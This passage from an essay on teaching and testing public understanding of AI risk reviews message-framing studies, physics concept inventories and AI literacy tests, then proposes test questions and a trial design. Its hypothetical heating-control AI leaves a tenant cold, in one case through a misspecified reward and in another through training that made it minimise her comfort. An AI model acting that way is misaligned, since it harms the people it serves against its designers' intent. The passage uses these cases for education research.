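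This method only ranks messages. Because people have to reject a message each time, one that loses to most of the others can still be convincing. A theme's average across three messages also depends heavily on how well each one is written. One of the mental health messages, about a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the average for its whole theme. A weak message could also have lowered the average for existential risk. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the paper itself reports that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

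Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a disaster unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026.

The ranking may well help a campaign decide which subject to lead with, although the participants only chose messages and didn't sign or join anything. It doesn't measure what they understood. One participant might have chosen a message about extinction while picturing the Terminator, and another who could explain the water controller perfectly might still have found the message about jobs more compelling because she could lose hers next year.

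Some critics object to any talk of extinction on the grounds that it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments during 2024, with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. (The first experiment asked only about capability, in a question that the researchers later decided had mixed up likelihood and impact.)

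Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People also still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

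This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers worry less about other problems. It doesn't show what years of such headlines do, or whether they affect which problems newspapers cover and governments address. It also doesn't show that anyone learned how AI could cause a catastrophe, because readers could have raised their ratings just because the headlines reported that experts were afraid. The frightening packet that Hou and colleagues gave their readers had the same limitation.

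### Tests with believable wrong answers

Physics teachers have dealt with a similar problem. By the mid-1980s, researchers had found that ordinary courses barely changed students' everyday ideas about force and motion. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test in which students choose between Newton's account and mistakes people actually make. Educators call this kind of test a concept inventory.

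One question is about a collision between a truck and a car, and the correct answer is that each exerts the same force on the other. Students who think heavier things exert more force choose one wrong answer, and those who think the car merely gets in the way choose another, so the teacher learns what a student believes as well as whether the student is right. Hestenes and colleagues list 28 misconceptions, along with the answers that suggest each one. They report that most physics professors think the questions are too trivial to be informative until they see their own students' results.

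They also say that a student may get a question right for the wrong reason, so teachers shouldn't read much into any single answer. Only someone who understands Newton's account will choose it consistently. A wrong answer sometimes only suggests a misconception. They say a teacher would need an interview or a written explanation to be sure that a student believes in a separate centrifugal force, for example.

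The results of a good test can also disappoint the people who wrote it. Eighteen Arizona teachers attended a six-week summer workshop on a new teaching method that one of the test's authors had developed. The researchers compared the teachers' classes from the year before with those from the year after, and found a clear improvement for only a couple of the teachers. Asking the teachers whether the workshop was useful would probably have produced a more favorable result.

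Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used the inventory and an earlier version of it to compare 62 physics courses with a total of 6,542 students. Some classes knew much more than others at the start, so he divided each class's average improvement by the largest improvement it could have made:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class that goes from 40 to 55 percent has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 0.25. A class that goes from 80 to 85 has the same gain, because it made 5 of a possible 20 points. Asterhan and Resnick used much the same idea in their experiment on evolution. In Hake's data, the measure had almost no correlation with the starting score (0.02), so it didn't favour classes that began ahead or behind.

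The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures and step-by-step laboratory exercises, had an average gain of 0.23. The 48 courses where students actively worked on problems and got immediate feedback by discussing them with classmates or teachers averaged 0.48, though seven of them gained less than 0.3. In 30 courses, students also took a separate test of problem-solving, and classes that did well on one test tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.91). This suggests that students hadn't just learned to spot the right answers on the inventory, though stronger classes would tend to do better on both tests.

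Hake used results that teachers sent him rather than assigning students to courses at random, and he points out that teachers with poor results usually keep them to themselves. The teachers who tried new methods may also have been unusually keen. His survey is still a useful model for research on AI risk, because he judged very different courses by the same test of what students understood. The score didn't depend on whether students had enjoyed the course or found physics important.

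### What tests of AI literacy cover

Most researchers who study AI literacy haven't used a test of this kind. Jones reviewed 39 studies of students in higher education and found that they mainly relied on students' ratings of themselves.

Some objective tests exist, but no known test has a question about why an AI system might do harm that nobody wanted. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* describes a concept inventory for middle-school pupils, with 20 multiple-choice questions based on its developers' own curriculum. According to Zhang and colleagues, one newer test covers what people know about generative AI and how well they use it, and another covers a range of skills drawn from earlier lists of AI competencies. Both include ethics or general competence, but an ethics question can easily be about privacy or cheating at school. *Meta AI literacy scale* describes a German test with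 questions on where people typically use AI, what "weak AI" can't do and what legal problems AI raises.

*Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* contains the closest published question, "What makes AI intelligent?" One answer option is that AI "acts rationally to achieve a particular goal as well as possible". This is presumably the correct answer, and it resembles the first of the four steps from a badly chosen objective to harm. A second question about what happens when the goal leaves something out would extend the test to misalignment.

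New questions can go out of date quickly. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found that an existing test still treated proving mathematical theorems and understanding irony as things that humans do better than AI, so people who had kept up with the field could lose marks for correct answers. The paper also criticised questions that rest on debatable claims, such as whether machines learn as people do. A question about the cause of harm in a fully described case should stay valid longer than one about what AI can or can't do this year.

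### Four sample questions

The questions below are an untested proposal. They ask learners to distinguish malice, indifference, malfunction and misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly separates misalignment from misuse, mistakes and structural risks. It notes that misalignment can be found by examining the model, whereas the other risks depend on how people are using it. Each case therefore has to describe both the system and its surroundings. Structural risks would need separate questions.

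All four questions begin in the same way:

> An AI system controls the heating in a block of flats. On a freezing night, the radiators in Mrs Lane's flat stay off.

Learners then read one more piece of information and choose the best explanation from this list:

- A. The system was trying to make her suffer.
- B. The system was pursuing something else, and her comfort counted for too little.
- C. Part of the system was broken.
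- D. Somebody used the system to hurt her.

After choosing, they explain their answer in a sentence or two and make a prediction.

| Further information | Best explanation | Prediction | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system earns points for saving gas, as long as the building's average temperature stays above 19 degrees. Her flat costs the most to heat. | B (indifference) | New insulation makes her flat cheap to heat, and the one upstairs now costs the most. Whose radiators will probably stay off? | The upstairs neighbour's |
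| 2. The system's goal is to keep every flat at 19 degrees. The thermometer in her flat has stuck at 23. | C (malfunction) | Somebody replaces the thermometer. Will her flat warm up? | Yes |
| 3. The system follows the landlord's orders. He wants her to move out and tells it to turn off her heating. | D (misuse) | An update makes the system follow orders more reliably. Will that help her? | No |
| 4. Engineers find that training has left the system choosing whichever plan makes her coldest, even when this wastes gas. Nobody intended this. | A (malice) | Gas is free for a day. Will the system heat her flat? | No |

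The fourth case keeps learners from doing well by rejecting malice every time. It describes a system that behaves like a water controller with a score of 3a − 2r. The case doesn't establish that the system feels hatred, and a teacher should say so when going over the answers. The system is also technically misaligned, since nobody wanted it to pursue this goal, but option B doesn't fit because her discomfort is the goal itself.

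Each question is worth three points, one each for the explanation, the prediction and the reason. For the first case, a good reason would be that the system saved gas by leaving the flat that was most expensive to heat cold, and that only the average temperature counted. A learner who chooses B but writes that the system "thought she wasn't worth heating" doesn't get the point for the reason, because nothing in the case suggests the system had that attitude. "It didn't care about her" earns the point only if the learner also says what the system was counting.

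The pattern of wrong answers is more useful than the total out of 12. Someone who chooses A in the first three cases probably holds the malice account, since random guessing would produce this only once in 64 attempts. In the first case, someone who chooses D may believe that harm must come from a bad actor, and someone who chooses C may think all AI harm is a glitch.

Four questions are too few for a real test, which would need several versions of each case in different settings. The wrong answers also need more work, because these four options come from surveys and interviews that mostly dealt with other questions, whereas physics researchers took theirs from interviews with students. Test writers should first give the cases to a few dozen people without any options and ask them to write their own explanations. These might include a common one that isn't on the list, such as that the programmers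 must have wanted this to happen.

Researchers can also ask how worried people are about AI and how likely they think a catastrophe is, but they should not grade the answers, because both the worry and the estimate depend partly on contested forecasts.

### A trial of four texts

The same questions could help to settle which kind of explanation works best for AI risk. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four texts of about 300 words:

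1. The refutation text says that it is wrong to think AI must hate people to harm them, then explains how a badly chosen score can lead to harm.
2. The mechanism text gives the same explanation, but neutral sentences replace the refutation.
3. The analogy text tells the story of Mickey's broom and explains how it corresponds to an AI system.
4. The control text is about something unrelated to harm, such as how companies build data centres.

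Comparing the first two texts would show whether naming the misconception helps. Comparing the second with the fourth would show how much the explanation achieves by itself, and comparing the second with the third would show whether a familiar story can achieve the same thing. Each text should have at least two versions, with different examples.

Half the participants would begin by explaining in their own words how AI could come to do serious harm. The other half would skip this, in case the question itself makes people think of killer robots. Everyone would answer the heating questions straight after reading. Two weeks later, they would answer different versions of those questions and take the transfer test about the hospital scheduler. The people scoring the written answers shouldn't know who read which text.

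The trial would have to be fairly large. Schroeder and Kucera's cautious estimate of the benefit of refutation was 0.28 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or about 270 if they allow for making three comparisons. If a quarter of the participants did not return after two weeks, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,440 people. A smaller trial could easily miss a real difference between two texts.

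The three parts of each question would help to explain the results. If people who read the refutation chose the right explanation more often than people who read only the mechanism, but their predictions were no more accurate, they probably learned which answer to reject and little else. If readers of the broom story did well on the heating questions but badly on the scheduler ones, the analogy might need a second example.

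Researchers should record worry before and after reading, and report it separately from the test scores. They should also ask anyone whose worry has changed why, because a reader who thinks "the company can change what earns points" and one who thinks "it isn't conscious, so it can't hurt us" might show the same fall on a rating scale.
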